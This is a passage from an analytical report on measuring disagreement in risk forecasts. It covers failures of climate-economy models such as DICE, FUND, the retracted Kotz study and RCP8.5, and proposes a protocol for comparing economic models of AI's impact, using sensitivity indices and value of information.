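On this scale, the optimist's switch more than triples the variance, while the pessimist's raises it by 9 percent. For small probabilities, log-odds are nearly equal to the logarithm of the probability.

Another advantage of log-odds is that the gap between two people's forecasts stays the same when they agree on how strong new evidence is. Suppose both camps in the adversarial collaboration saw something they agreed was ten times as likely if a catastrophe was coming as if one wasn't. By Bayes' rule, each would multiply their odds by ten. The median sceptic would go from 0.12 to 1.2 percent and the median concerned participant from 20 to 71 percent. The gap between them would more than triple in percentage points but would not change in log-odds.

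Whether one disagreement is larger than another can depend on the scale used to measure them. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for the chance that more than 60 percent of people would die within a five-year period before 2100. The median answers were 32 percent for the concerned group and 1 percent for the sceptics. This gap of 31 percentage points is wider than the 20-point gap in the final estimates for existential catastrophe. But it is smaller when measured in odds, because the concerned group's odds are only about 47 times the sceptics', compared with about 208 times for existential catastrophe.

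The choice of uncertainty measure also affects which questions seem worth answering. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a hypothetical sceptic who puts the risk at 1 percent and gives a crux a 20 percent chance of coming true. The sceptic would raise the estimate to 3.37 percent if the crux came true and lower it to 0.41 percent if it didn't. The crux's first-order index is 1.4 percent, but measured by entropy, which is based on logarithms, learning the answer would remove about 9 percent of the sceptic's uncertainty.

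Log-odds also have drawbacks. A probability of 0 or 100 percent has infinite log-odds, so Bates changed such answers to 1 and 99 percent. Bates left answers of 99.9 percent unchanged, so respondents who gave that answer counted as more certain than those who answered 100 percent. The scale also gives great weight to the difference between 0.1 and 0.001 percent, which few people can judge reliably. Borgonovo's delta avoids the choice of scale, but it can't divide a disagreement into shares.

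Percentage points are still the right unit for counting expected harm. Cutting a risk from 20 to 10 percent prevents 100 times as many expected deaths as cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1 percent, although the changes in log-odds are similar. Neither scale matters much for some decisions. One sceptic said that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25 percent chance, because both are far too high.

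## How did climate-economy models fail?

Nordhaus developed the first version of DICE around 1990, and governments have since used several such climate-economy models to set climate policy. Many of the models' errors have become known in that time.

### Damage functions with little evidence behind them

A damage function converts warming into lost output. The 2023 version of DICE, which Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) describe in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, uses

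$$\Omega(T)=0.003467\,T^2,$$

where $T$ is warming in degrees Celsius since pre-industrial times and $\Omega$ is the share of output lost. The loss is 3.12 percent at 3°C and 12.5 percent at 6°C.

The curve is so simple that a single data point, the damage estimate for 3°C, determines it. Barrage and Nordhaus built that estimate from three parts. A survey of published studies gave 1.62 percent, and a study of climate tipping points added 1 percent. They added the last 0.5 percent on their own judgement, partly to cover damage that nobody has measured reliably. The surveyed studies mostly leave out extreme weather, the loss of species and social unrest.

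The economist Robert Pindyck thinks such damage functions are worthless for large temperature increases. In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), he called them "completely made up, with no theoretical or empirical foundation". No economic theory gives their shape, and no data show what happens to an economy in the decades after 5°C of warming. Some of the supporting evidence was also circular. Nordhaus had justified an earlier damage function by citing the IPCC's estimate that 4°C of warming would cause losses of 1 to 5 percent of GDP, but the IPCC had taken that range from a survey of integrated assessment models.

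The table shows how much the shape matters by comparing DICE's function with a cubic curve that gives the same loss at 3°C and with a function that Weitzman proposed in 2012.

| Warming | DICE-2023 | Cubic | Weitzman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 3°C | 3.1% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| 6°C | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |

These curves differ by a factor of four at 6°C but would be hard to tell apart using evidence from moderate warming. Barrage and Nordhaus partly agree with Pindyck here, since they put a "warning label" on their function for large temperature increases and say they calibrated it for 1 to 4°C.

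Pindyck also objects that DICE subtracts damage from each year's output, whereas he expects warming to slow economic growth, so that losses compound. If warming lowered annual growth by 0.3 percentage points for 75 years, output would end up 20 percent lower than without warming.

Defenders of the models argue that experts who estimate climate damage without one still have some model in their heads, and that it is better to write it down. Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, answers that a large computer model makes guesses look scientific, and that its builder can choose inputs to get almost any result. He would rather ask experts for plausible sizes and probabilities of a catastrophe and keep the calculation simple. (He doesn't conclude that governments should wait. He sees cutting emissions as insurance.)

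The economists Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock (2017) accept much of Pindyck's criticism but not his remedy. They want a method that outsiders can replicate and that shows researchers which uncertainties to work on, and they think it would be a mistake to abandon the models just as new research promises to improve them. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues say that a decade of better data and computing has already weakened Pindyck's case. The defenders are right that critics can find mistakes more easily in an explicit model, but better data help mainly at temperatures close to those the world has already experienced.

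GATE's curve from computing power to automated tasks has the same weakness, as does any growth model that economists fit to small productivity gains and then apply to full automation. Data on AI arrive within months, so modellers can correct the lower part of such a curve much sooner than climate economists can. But physics constrains DICE's climate equations, whereas no physical law determines how many tasks a given amount of computing power will automate.

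### Catastrophic tails

An average damage estimate can miss most of the risk if there is a small chance of something far worse. One reason to expect such a tail is feedback, because warming causes changes, such as melting ice, that lead to more warming. Pindyck uses a standard formula for climate sensitivity:

$$\lambda=\frac{\lambda_0}{1-f},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the warming from doubled carbon dioxide without feedback, about 1.2°C, and $f$ is the strength of the feedback. If $f$ is 0.6, climate sensitivity is 3°C. Lowering $f$ to 0.4 reduces it by only 1°C, but raising $f$ to 0.8 doubles it to 6°C. Scientists who are equally unsure in both directions about $f$ should therefore be much more worried about high warming than hopeful about low warming.

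In 2009 Weitzman showed how such a tail could dominate the calculation, a result he called the dismal theorem. When $\eta$ is 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of what it was. The table shows that value multiplied by the probability of each disaster, for two invented sets of probabilities.

| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra dollar | Fat tail: probability | Fat tail: product | Thin tail: probability | Thin tail: product |
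|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 1% | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.001% | 0.1 |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 0.000001% | 0.01 |

With the thin tail, the products add up to about 1.1 however far the table continues. With the fat tail, each worse disaster adds ten times as much as the one before, so the total is infinite. Society should then be willing to give up almost anything today to have a little more after a catastrophe.

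Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. As consumption approaches zero, the tail of the probability distribution has to stay fat and the value of an extra dollar has to rise without limit. He added that people with such preferences would spend nearly everything they had on preventing asteroid strikes, which nobody does.

Limiting the value of a dollar makes the total finite, but the total then depends on the limit. In the fat-tailed example, a limit of 10,000 gives a total of about 12, and a limit of one million gives about 122. Nordhaus is therefore right that the infinity comes from the assumptions, but he doesn't show what a sensible finite total would be. Metcalf and Stock note that the case for paying a potentially large sum for insurance holds despite the technical objections. They also warn against looking only at the tail, because ordinary warming is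 likely to do serious harm in many developing countries.

Korinek and colleagues' AI growth scenarios leave out catastrophe, and Carlsmith's estimate of catastrophic risk does not model the economy. AI research also has a feedback much like the climate's. If returns to research are $\gamma$, doubling research effort eventually multiplies the stock of ideas by $2^{\gamma/(1-\gamma)}$. This factor is 1.45 at Korinek and colleagues' value of 0.35, about 5 at 0.7, and 512 at 0.9. The Earth's long record of fairly stable temperatures suggests that the climate's $f$ is below 1, but there is no comparable evidence to rule out a $\gamma$ of 1 or more.

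### Errors in data and code

Some failures were simple mistakes that took years to find. In 2009 the economist Richard Tol, who created FUND, collected 14 published estimates of how warming would affect human welfare and fitted a curve to them. The curve suggested that benefits would increase until the world had warmed by about 1.1°C.

Five years later, Tol (2014) reported in *Correction and Update* that two estimates in his table had lost their minus signs, so losses appeared as gains. One of the two was also wrong in his chart and analysis. He also added two estimates he had overlooked and five newer ones.

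The statistician Andrew Gelman examined the episode in *A whole fleet of gremlins* (2014). With the signs corrected, only one of the original studies showed a clear benefit from warming, a gain of 2.3 percent at 1°C, and Tol had written that study. Gelman suspects that each error made the others harder to notice. With other gains on the chart, the 2.3 percent looked normal, and Tol's 2009 paper stated that no estimate was an obvious outlier.

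The correction contained errors too. In a comment on the journal's website, Ward (2014) pointed out that it still listed one estimate at 2.5°C of warming, although the original study had used 3°C. The journal's editors then worked with Tol and outside researchers on another correction, according to Retraction Watch's *Second correx for controversial paper on the financial benefits of climate change*. Some of the original errors had also spread to an IPCC chapter that Tol helped lead. HuffPost's *Significant Errors in Study Suggesting Global Warming is Good for the World* reports that the IPCC removed them before publishing the final version in October 2014.

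Tol argued that his updated results showed less harm from severe warming than his earlier ones, and therefore reduced the expected benefits of climate policy. Gelman replied that this comparison depended on the old curve, which Tol had extended to 5.5°C from data that went only slightly past 3°C. Gelman also thought the method was wrong, because Tol had treated the estimates as measurements of a single curve when they came from different models, each with its own curve.

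FUND had an error in its code. In *Climate damages in the FUND model*, Ackerman and Munitz (2012) added switches to the software to turn its features on and off. They found that the version used by the US government projected a net benefit from climate change in agriculture. Ackerman wrote in the Center for Progressive Reform's *Costs of Inaction* that one of the agricultural equations came dangerously close to dividing by zero.

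A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the effect of warming on farming is zero today, peaks at a temperature rise of $T^*$ and is a 1 percent loss at 3°C. The only parabola that fits is

$$A(T)=\frac{-1}{9-6T^*}\left(T^2-2T^*T\right).$$

The equation's denominator is zero when $T^*$ is 1.5. At a $T^*$ of 1.49, the equation gives a 37 percent gain at the supposed best temperature, but at 1.51 it gives a 38 percent loss. FUND draws the best temperature at random from a very wide distribution. For South America, the middle 95 percent runs from 17°C below historical levels to 17°C above, so a draw can easily land near a critical value.

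With a discount rate of 3 percent, FUND's social cost of carbon was $6 per ton of carbon dioxide. Extra heating and cooling added $8 and all other damage outside agriculture added $4, while the benefit to agriculture subtracted $6. Ackerman estimated that quick fixes to the agricultural equations would raise the total by $10 to $16.

Tol and David Anthoff published a response, and Tol asked the journal to retract or correct the article. According to Ackerman's *The Tol controversy*, the journal refused, and dozens of economists, including Nordhaus, signed a statement calling the article a legitimate contribution. Tol replied to a second critique in 2016. His reply, *Debating Climate Economics*, which shares its main title with the earlier report on the Stern Review, argues that Ackerman and Munitz's concerns are not new and repeat old mistakes, but it ends with a few improvements to FUND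 that those concerns prompted. By Ackerman's account, FUND's developers had already scheduled a fix for the denominator, so that problem seems to have been real. Its effect on the carbon cost is less certain, because the $10 to $16 covers several changes.

The third and most recent case is an April 2024 study in *Nature* by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). It estimated that climate change would reduce average income by 19 percent by 2049, at a cost of $38 trillion a year. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a forum of central banks and regulators, used the study to update its climate scenarios, as EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* recounts.

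Two critiques appeared in August 2025. One showed that faulty data for Uzbekistan greatly affected the results. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that the original study projected a 62 percent loss of world GDP by 2100, about three times the loss projected in similar earlier work, and that leaving out Uzbekistan brought the projection close to the earlier ones. In the other critique, Christof Schötz, who also works at PIK, argued that the study underestimated its uncertainty because it ignored correlations between regions.

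Such correlations can matter as much as those between related climate models. If the errors of 100 regions have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, an analyst who treats the regions as independent will report a margin of error less than a quarter of its true size.

Kotz and colleagues retracted the paper in December 2025. By then they had corrected the data and changed their method, which lowered the estimated loss by mid-century from 19 to 17 percent and widened the uncertainty. In *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), PIK accepts responsibility for the error but maintains that climate damage will cost more than preventing it. Schötz says the revision still omits many strong correlations between distant regions with linked economies. The small change in the central estimate is only partly reassuring, because the dispute is now mainly about its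 uncertainty.

AI forecasting models have had similar errors, such as the programming mistake in the model behind *AI 2027*, which critics found within months. New data will also expose a bad forecast for 2027 much sooner than a bad one for 2049. But an error in METR's time horizons could spread through many forecasts, as the faulty Uzbek data did.

### Technology costs that fell faster than expected

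Climate-economy models must also estimate the cost of replacing fossil fuels, and most of them were much too pessimistic about solar power. In 2022 Rupert Way and colleagues compared 2,905 model projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was a fall of 2.6 percent a year, and none reached 6 percent. The actual rate was 15 percent. Over ten years, the average projection implied a 23 percent fall and every projection implied less than 46 percent, but the cost fell by about 80 percent.

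Many models set a minimum cost for solar power or limited how fast it could spread. These assumptions reinforce each other when a model also allows costs to fall with experience. If solar is expensive in the model, little of it gets built, so the industry gains little experience and solar stays expensive.

Way and colleagues instead extrapolated from how a technology's cost had changed as its cumulative production grew, and found that a fast move to clean energy would probably save money. In 2023 Femke Nijsse and colleagues concluded that solar might come to dominate electricity supply even without new climate policies, though weak grids and a lack of finance in poorer countries could hold it back.

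DICE doesn't model solar power separately. It has a "backstop", a technology that can replace all fossil fuels at a given price. Barrage and Nordhaus set that price at $515 per ton of carbon dioxide in 2050, based on results from detailed energy models. It falls by 1 percent a year until then and by 0.1 percent a year afterwards. The share of world output needed to eliminate emissions is

$$\psi=\frac{p_B\,\sigma_E}{\theta_2},$$

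where $p_B$ is the backstop price, $\sigma_E$ is emissions per dollar of output and $\theta_2$, which is 2.6, sets how steeply costs rise as cuts get deeper. This share falls from 11 percent in 2020 to 2.7 percent in 2100, but the backstop price falls by only about 30 percent over those 80 years. Most of the improvement comes from an economy that emits less per dollar anyway. If the price were half as high, eliminating emissions would cost half as much.

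Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that their backstop is expensive by some estimates. A high price is easier to defend for the backstop than for solar panels, because the backstop also has to replace fuel in aircraft and cement kilns, whose emissions are among the hardest to eliminate. Still, a model that takes its costs from other models will reproduce their pessimistic cost estimates.

Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity has the same flaw because he assumes that AI gets no cheaper. Modellers can check AI prices every month and quickly update this assumption. But AI trends cover a much shorter period than the decades of data on falling solar costs, so simply extending them could lead to errors in the other direction.

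### Carbon removal that existed mainly in models

Models that search for the cheapest way to meet a climate target often produce plans that emit more now and remove carbon dioxide from the air later. Discounting makes later removal look cheaper. At a 5 percent discount rate, removing a ton in 50 years for $200 has a present cost of about $17, which is less than the cost of cutting a ton today for $50. At Stern's 1.4 percent rate, the present cost of removal is about $100, so cutting today is cheaper.

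By 2014, most scenarios that met strict climate targets depended on removing carbon dioxide from the air. Sabine Fuss and colleagues counted 116 scenarios that were likely to keep warming below 2°C, and in 101 of them the world eventually removed more carbon dioxide than it emitted. Many relied on growing crops, burning them for energy and burying the carbon. Ten years later, an industry survey found that all methods other than forestry and similar land management together removed about 1.3 million tons a year, compared with yearly emissions of around 40 billion tons.

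The models included the price of carbon removal but left out much of what could prevent it. Gaurav Gharde of the University of Manchester argued in a conference debate that relying on removal postpones emissions cuts and causes conflicts over land in poorer countries (summarised in *Beyond integrated assessments to understand climate impacts*, Chapman, Lamb and colleagues, 2025). In the UK, tree-planting targets based on scenarios that rely on removal have clashed with local wishes and wildlife protection.

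Rachel Warren of the University of East Anglia defended the models as essential when researchers use them openly, and called for open data and for designing the models with their users. Defenders can also argue that a scenario shows what meeting a target would require, not whether it can be done. That defence is sound in principle, but it works only if policymakers see how much carbon removal a scenario assumes. Participants gave a more encouraging example from Vienna, where planners revised a model-based home heating plan after surveys showed that residents opposed it.

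GATE's results also include quantities that may be impossible to achieve, such as AI investment of $25 trillion in a single year. Anyone can see the mismatch within months by comparing that figure with companies' actual spending, but it took much longer to notice how slowly carbon removal was growing.

### A high-end scenario used as a baseline

A scenario shows what would follow from certain assumptions, but readers often take it as a forecast. The best-known case is RCP8.5, a path that climate scientists adopted around 2011 to study the effects of very high emissions. The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. The path's designers placed it near the top of the range for a world without climate policy, yet many later studies called it "business as usual".

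In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that this label was misleading. RCP8.5 requires coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100, which looked increasingly unlikely. Existing policies pointed to warming of about 3°C instead of nearly 5°C. With DICE's damage function, 5°C causes a loss of 8.7 percent and 3°C a loss of 3.1 percent, so using RCP8.5 as the baseline almost triples the estimated damage. The 62 percent loss in the retracted *Nature* paper was also for RCP8.5.

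Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 the same year. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1 percent of the scenario's, and considered it a useful guide up to the middle of the century. Both sides can be right, because the emissions paths differ much more after 2050 than before it. RCP8.5 also remains useful for studying what could happen if the climate or the economy turns out worse than expected, as long as nobody presents it as the most likely future.

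"Business as usual" is ambiguous. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues use it for a world with no effort to cut emissions, whereas the baseline in DICE-2023 includes existing climate policies. A study that measures the benefit of new policies against the no-effort baseline will also count the effect of policies already in place.

Readers can make the same mistake with GATE's default growth rate or with the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. AI scenarios are usually easier to check, though. RCP8.5 took about a decade to lose its place as a common baseline, while forecasters could compare *AI 2027* with events after little more than a year.

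### Which failures would a sensitivity analysis have caught?

A global sensitivity analysis would probably have found the problem in FUND. When random draws bring a denominator close to zero, a few runs produce enormous results, and the estimated sensitivity indices keep jumping as the analyst adds runs. Changing one input at a time from its central value could easily have missed the problem.

Repeating the analysis with one country left out each time would also have easily exposed the problem with the Uzbek data. That test would not have revealed the correlations between regions, because the margin of error is too narrow whichever country is left out. An analyst would have had to vary the statistical method as well as the data to find the correlations.

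When Anderson and colleagues varied all of DICE's inputs, they found that the exponent in its damage function was among the most influential, but their analysis could not show what the exponent should be. Pindyck goes further and argues that assigning arbitrary probabilities to an arbitrary function teaches us nothing. He is right that this can't produce a reliable estimate of the damage. But sensitivity analysis is still useful because it can measure how much arbitrary inputs affect the models' results, and those huge effects are his own case against the models.

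Global sensitivity analysis can also show how much a distribution's tail affects the result, if the analyst varies the shape of each distribution as well as its width. In earlier work, Pindyck gave three plausible distributions for future warming the same mean and variance, and found that they led to very different estimates of how much society should pay to avoid the warming.

Modellers tested how much their scenarios depended on capturing and burying carbon. The IPCC reported in 2014 that excluding this technology more than doubled the typical cost of staying below about 2°C, and that many models could not meet the target without it. These tests could not show whether engineers would build the technology in time.

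Most sensitivity analyses would have missed the solar error. An analyst who took the range for cost reductions from existing projections would have set the upper limit at 6 percent a year, so no run would have included the 15 percent that actually occurred. With RCP8.5, an analysis can measure how strongly results depend on the emissions path, but the analyst still has to decide how much weight each path deserves.

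Sensitivity analysis offers little protection against errors like Tol's missing minus signs. Leaving out one study at a time might have shown that a few estimates had a large influence on his curve, but a loss entered as a gain still looks like an ordinary number, so someone had to check the original papers to find the mistakes.

Sensitivity analysis can't assign an index to an effect that is missing from a model's equations. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues report that most economic models of climate change left out the feedbacks by which warming causes the land and oceans to absorb less carbon, and that this made their recommended carbon prices too low. Researchers discovered the omission by comparing these models with the ones climate scientists use, and Barrage and Nordhaus then gave DICE new climate equations. Economists who model AI have no better-tested model of automation to compare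 theirs with.

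## How could a comparison of AI impact models be run?

Economists who model AI could compare their models, as climate economists have long done. So far, nobody appears to have run several AI impact models on the same inputs or built a common database of their assumptions and results.

Parts of such a project exist. Cunningham's collection of fourteen growth forecasts is the closest to a database. It lists each forecast's main assumptions but has many gaps, because the forecasters studied different things. Eight of the fourteen don't cover what happens to labour's share of income. AI Frontiers put nine forecasts on one chart by applying their growth rates to US GDP, although Epoch AI's rate is for the whole world and McKinsey's covers 47 countries. This makes the outputs easier to compare, but not the inputs.

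Two surveys each provide part of what a comparison needs. Karger and colleagues measured disagreement among experts but didn't run their answers through a model. Korinek and colleagues ran thousands of people's answers through only one model.

Shared scenarios also exist. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives officials five scenarios as a common baseline for planning. They differ on six uncertainties, including capability, adoption and job losses, and have no probabilities. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes an International Monetary Fund workshop that compared two speeds of adoption while assuming the same rapid progress in AI. The workshop relied on discussion among experts, but a model comparison would hold capability constant in the same way.

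Calls for a full comparison are rare. Sarma and colleagues come closest, asking for a public record of the assumptions in leading timeline models, independent replication, and competing models with different structures. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, propose seven groups of indicators to track, but the methods they highlight don't include comparing models. Carlsen, Nykvist and colleagues (2024), in *Chasing artificial intelligence in shared socioeconomic pathways*, want to add AI to the common set of social and economic futures that climate researchers use. That could give climate models a shared assumption about AI, but it wouldn't test the AI impact models.

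### A proposed protocol

The protocol below is a proposal assembled from climate practice, and no organisation has adopted it.

1. Choose outputs that every model can report, including some whose true values will be known within one to three years.
2. Translate each model's inputs into a shared list.
3. Run every model on its authors' values, on harmonised values, and on each expert's own set of values.
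4. Calculate sensitivity indices within each model, then treat the choice of model as one more input.
5. Publish the runs, score the near-term forecasts and repeat.

A central body could endorse the protocol and store the results, as in the climate platform that Fujimori and colleagues propose. They also want each proposal to state the minimum features a model needs to take part. A comparison of AI models might require each model to link GDP to the share of work that AI does.

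Nobody can check a forecast of GDP in 2050 for decades, so the first step also needs nearer targets. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting milestones 6 to 24 months away. AI Frontiers suggests comparing the wages of copywriters with those of nurses, teachers and tradespeople. If wages fell only for copywriters, that would support Acemoglu's view that AI mainly automates easy tasks. Other possible targets are AI use in heavily regulated industries such as health care, and patents per dollar of research spending.

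GDP growth is a poor early test. Suppose productivity growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point for reasons unrelated to AI. If the years are independent, a three-year average still has a standard deviation of 0.58 points. The forecasts of Acemoglu and of Aghion and Bunel differ by 0.61 points, so three years of data would hardly be enough to distinguish them. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, almost all the divergence comes after 2027. Modelers should therefore also report intermediate results, such as the share of work that people do with AI.

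Converting models' inputs to the same units can reveal agreement. In Acemoglu's formula, AI is profitable to use for 0.199 × 0.23 = 4.6 percent of tasks and saves 27 percent of labour costs on each. In the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, people use AI for 4 percent of work, with a gain of 0.30 in logarithms. Acemoglu's saving is $-\ln(1-0.27)=0.31$ in the same units. The two models' inputs are almost identical, except that Acemoglu's changes take ten years and the modest scenario's happen by 2030.

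The organisers would have to check each translation by comparing results, and correct for differences in accounting that would otherwise look like disagreements about AI. For example, Acemoglu's inputs give a productivity gain of 0.86 percent in the formula of Korinek and colleagues but 0.70 percent in his own. The results differ mostly because his formula uses the cost saving itself instead of its logarithm, and partly because the two formulas use slightly different labour shares.

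*GATE* is harder to translate because it calculates the share of tasks that AI can do, while Korinek and colleagues take that share as given. The organisers could run the comparison twice. First, they would adjust GATE until it followed a prescribed automation path, to see how each model turns automation into growth. Then they would let GATE calculate its own path and feed that path into Korinek and colleagues' simpler model. Both models have public online versions, so outsiders could try a small part of this comparison now.

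In the third step, runs on the authors' values help to catch errors, because they should reproduce the published results. Runs on harmonised values show what the equations contribute to the disagreement, and runs on each expert's own set of values keep that person's answers together.

The project should publish each model's Sobol indices for several sets of input ranges. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018) points out that the usefulness of these indices depends on how robust they are to changes in the ranges.

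### Two models and two experts

Suppose a project has two models. In the bottleneck model, tasks that only people can do limit growth. In the feedback model, AI speeds up research and investment. A sceptic and an optimist each fill in the shared list of inputs, and the organisers run both lists through both models. The growth figures are invented.

| Annual growth | Sceptic's inputs | Optimist's inputs | Average |
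|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck model | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| Feedback model | 4% | 20% | 12% |
| Average | 3% | 13% | 8% |

If the sceptic had built the bottleneck model and the optimist the feedback model, their published forecasts would be 2 and 20 percent. A reader couldn't tell from those two numbers alone whether the gap comes from the equations or the inputs. Running both models on the same inputs wouldn't settle this either, because the gap depends on whose inputs are used. The models differ by 2 percentage points on the sceptic's inputs and by 14 on the optimist's.

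With all four results, the split is simple. Their variance is 50, which has three parts:

- **Model:** The two models' averages are each 4 points from the overall average of 8, which contributes $4^2=16$, or 32 percent.
- **Experts' inputs:** The averages for the two sets of inputs are each 5 points from 8, which contributes $5^2=25$, or 50 percent.
- **Interaction:** The remaining 9, or 18 percent, arises because the optimist's inputs raise growth much more in the feedback model than in the bottleneck model.

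The choice of model therefore has a first-order index of 32 percent and a total index of 50 percent. A project should report both, because the first-order index alone would understate how much the choice of model matters. It should also report the same breakdown for the logarithm of growth, where the model still accounts for 32 percent, but the inputs account for 66 percent and the interaction for only 2 percent.

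If the experts give ranges instead of single values, the variance has a fourth part. Suppose growth has a standard deviation of 5 points within each cell of the table. The average variance within cells is then 25, and the total is 75. One third of the total is therefore due to uncertainty, which would remain even if the two experts agreed on their central inputs and on a model. With a larger panel, Shapley effects could divide the 50 percent due to inputs among capability, adoption and the other inputs.

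The table gives the models equal weight, but the experts may not. Suppose the sceptic gives the bottleneck model a 90 percent chance of being right, and the optimist gives the feedback model 80 percent. Their forecasts are then 2.2 and 17.2 percent, a gap of 15 points instead of the 10 with equal weights. The organisers should therefore also ask each expert how much they trust each model.

Climate researchers have already treated the choice of model as an input in this way. The Dutch environmental agency PBL's *The importance of understanding differences in climate policy scenario outcomes* summarises a study that separated the effect of model choice from the effects of climate targets and other assumptions. In every model, meeting the Paris goals required a large cut in fossil fuel use, but the mix of wind, solar and other renewables depended heavily on the model. Al Khourdajie, Skea and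 Green did a similar analysis in *Climate ambition, background scenario or the model?*, using a measure related to the Shapley effect. They found that a few outputs, such as hydrogen use, had outlying results for particular combinations of model, scenario and climate ambition, and they consider advice to policymakers least reliable for those outputs. The 20 percent growth figure in the invented table is this kind of result, because it occurs only when the optimist's inputs are combined with the feedback model.

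### Which answers would change a decision?

The input that causes most of the variance isn't always the one most worth studying. The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if someone learns an uncertain quantity first. For an input $X$, a choice $a$ and an outcome worth $U$, it is

$$\mathrm{VOI}(X)=\mathbb{E}_X\!\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid X]\right]-\max_a\mathbb{E}[U(a)].$$

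Suppose a government is deciding whether to set up a $10 billion income support scheme for workers who lose their jobs to AI. The scheme prevents $30 billion of harm if these workers find new jobs slowly and none if they find them quickly. Both cases are equally likely. The table shows the results in billions of dollars.

| | Workers find jobs quickly | Workers find jobs slowly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
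| Set up the scheme | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | −30 | −15 |

Without more information, the government should set up the scheme. If it first learned that workers would find jobs quickly, it would do nothing and save $10 billion. The chance of this is 50 percent, so the information is worth $5 billion. A survey that was right only 80 percent of the time would still be worth $2 billion.

Now suppose that AI is also equally likely to add $100 billion or $500 billion to national income, whatever the government decides. If the government does nothing, this productivity gain accounts for more than 99 percent of the variance in the country's total gain or loss (a variance of 40,000, compared with 225 from the speed of finding jobs). Yet learning its size would not help the government decide, because setting up the scheme is the better choice either way. A project that funded research according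 to variance alone would therefore study productivity and ignore how quickly people find jobs, the only one of the two questions whose answer could change the policy.

The value of information depends on the decision it informs. AI Frontiers warns that governments might borrow against AI-driven growth that never arrives. For a finance ministry deciding how much to borrow, the size of the productivity gain could be the most valuable thing to learn.

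An answer also has to arrive before the decision it is meant to inform. Sarma and colleagues note that retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to prepare, so a government that waits for job losses to appear in the statistics may be too late. They also identify investments that make sense whenever advanced AI arrives, such as expertise in evaluating AI systems. A more accurate forecast of when it will arrive wouldn't change the decision to make those investments, but governments could use it to decide when to revisit policies that do depend on timing.

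### Obstacles and possible answers

Some concepts in one model have no equivalent in another. The climate field still has this problem after decades of comparisons. *ML-IAM v1.0* (2026), which trains an emulator on a database of climate scenarios, left out 75 families of models, 74 of which had no reported values for any of the technology and cost inputs it used. Reporting capital costs alone would have allowed it to include 42 of them. *ML-IAM v1.0* concludes that a single format for every input may be impractical, and recommends reporting the inputs that most models share and publishing the others separately. An AI project could do the same.

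Even an input that the models share can be ambiguous. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the share of human tasks AI can do depends on which tasks people still perform. They estimate that machines have probably already taken over more than 80 percent of the tasks people did in 1800. The project would need a fixed list of tasks from one year, weighted by spending, with new tasks recorded separately.

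AI companies hold much of the best evidence on how much AI is speeding up research. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies record this evidence in standard formats, so that they could share totals with regulators or a trusted group without publishing the details. Climate modelling offers a partial precedent, as the IAMC's *Call for scenario submissions to the Scenario Compass Initiative* lets teams keep all rights to their data and share results with IPCC authors before public release. An AI company could run the protocol on private inputs and publish only the results, although an independent auditor would have to check the inputs.

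The organisers should also be independent of the companies whose future they forecast, as Sarma and colleagues recommend, and should disclose who pays them. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a new model's performance.

AI impact models also go out of date quickly. The Government Office for Science developed its first scenarios for 2030 in 2023, published them in April 2025 and replaced them in June 2026. By METR's measure, the length of software tasks that AI could complete grew from about 4 minutes to 12 hours between March 2024 and February 2026. Climate researchers are taking from 2026 to 2030 to review their shared pathways, according to the University of Denver's *Scenario Evolution Process*. An AI project on that schedule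 would publish results about systems no longer in use. A comparison of AI impact models would need a short protocol that teams could rerun every few months and a dated copy of each model. Running the old copy on new data would show how much of a revised forecast came from the data and how much from changes to the equations.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, an observation about progress in computer chips that became a target for the industry. A forecast of rapid AI growth could attract the investment that makes it come true, while a forecast of mass unemployment could prompt policies that prevent it. The project could reduce this problem by asking for forecasts under stated policies and levels of investment, then scoring only those whose conditions came about. The Government Office for Science leaves new UK policies out of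 its scenarios so that officials can use the scenarios to test such policies.

A mistake that the models share is the hardest problem to detect. At least three of the forecasts in Cunningham's collection (Acemoglu's, the International Monetary Fund's and the Penn Wharton Budget Model's) use the same figure, 23 percent, for the share of exposed tasks on which using AI is cost-effective. The Bank for International Settlements based its assumption of 1.5 extra percentage points of growth partly on Goldman Sachs's forecast. If either figure is wrong, so are the forecasts that rely on it, and their agreement makes the figure look better supported than it is.

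*A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* (2026) addresses a similar problem in climate research, where collections of scenarios contain whatever teams happened to produce. It proposes weighting scenarios along several dimensions instead of treating the collection as a designed sample. A project comparing AI impact models could give less weight to models that share equations or data. It could also have teams submit their first results before seeing anyone else's, and pay a separate team to look for assumptions that all the models share.

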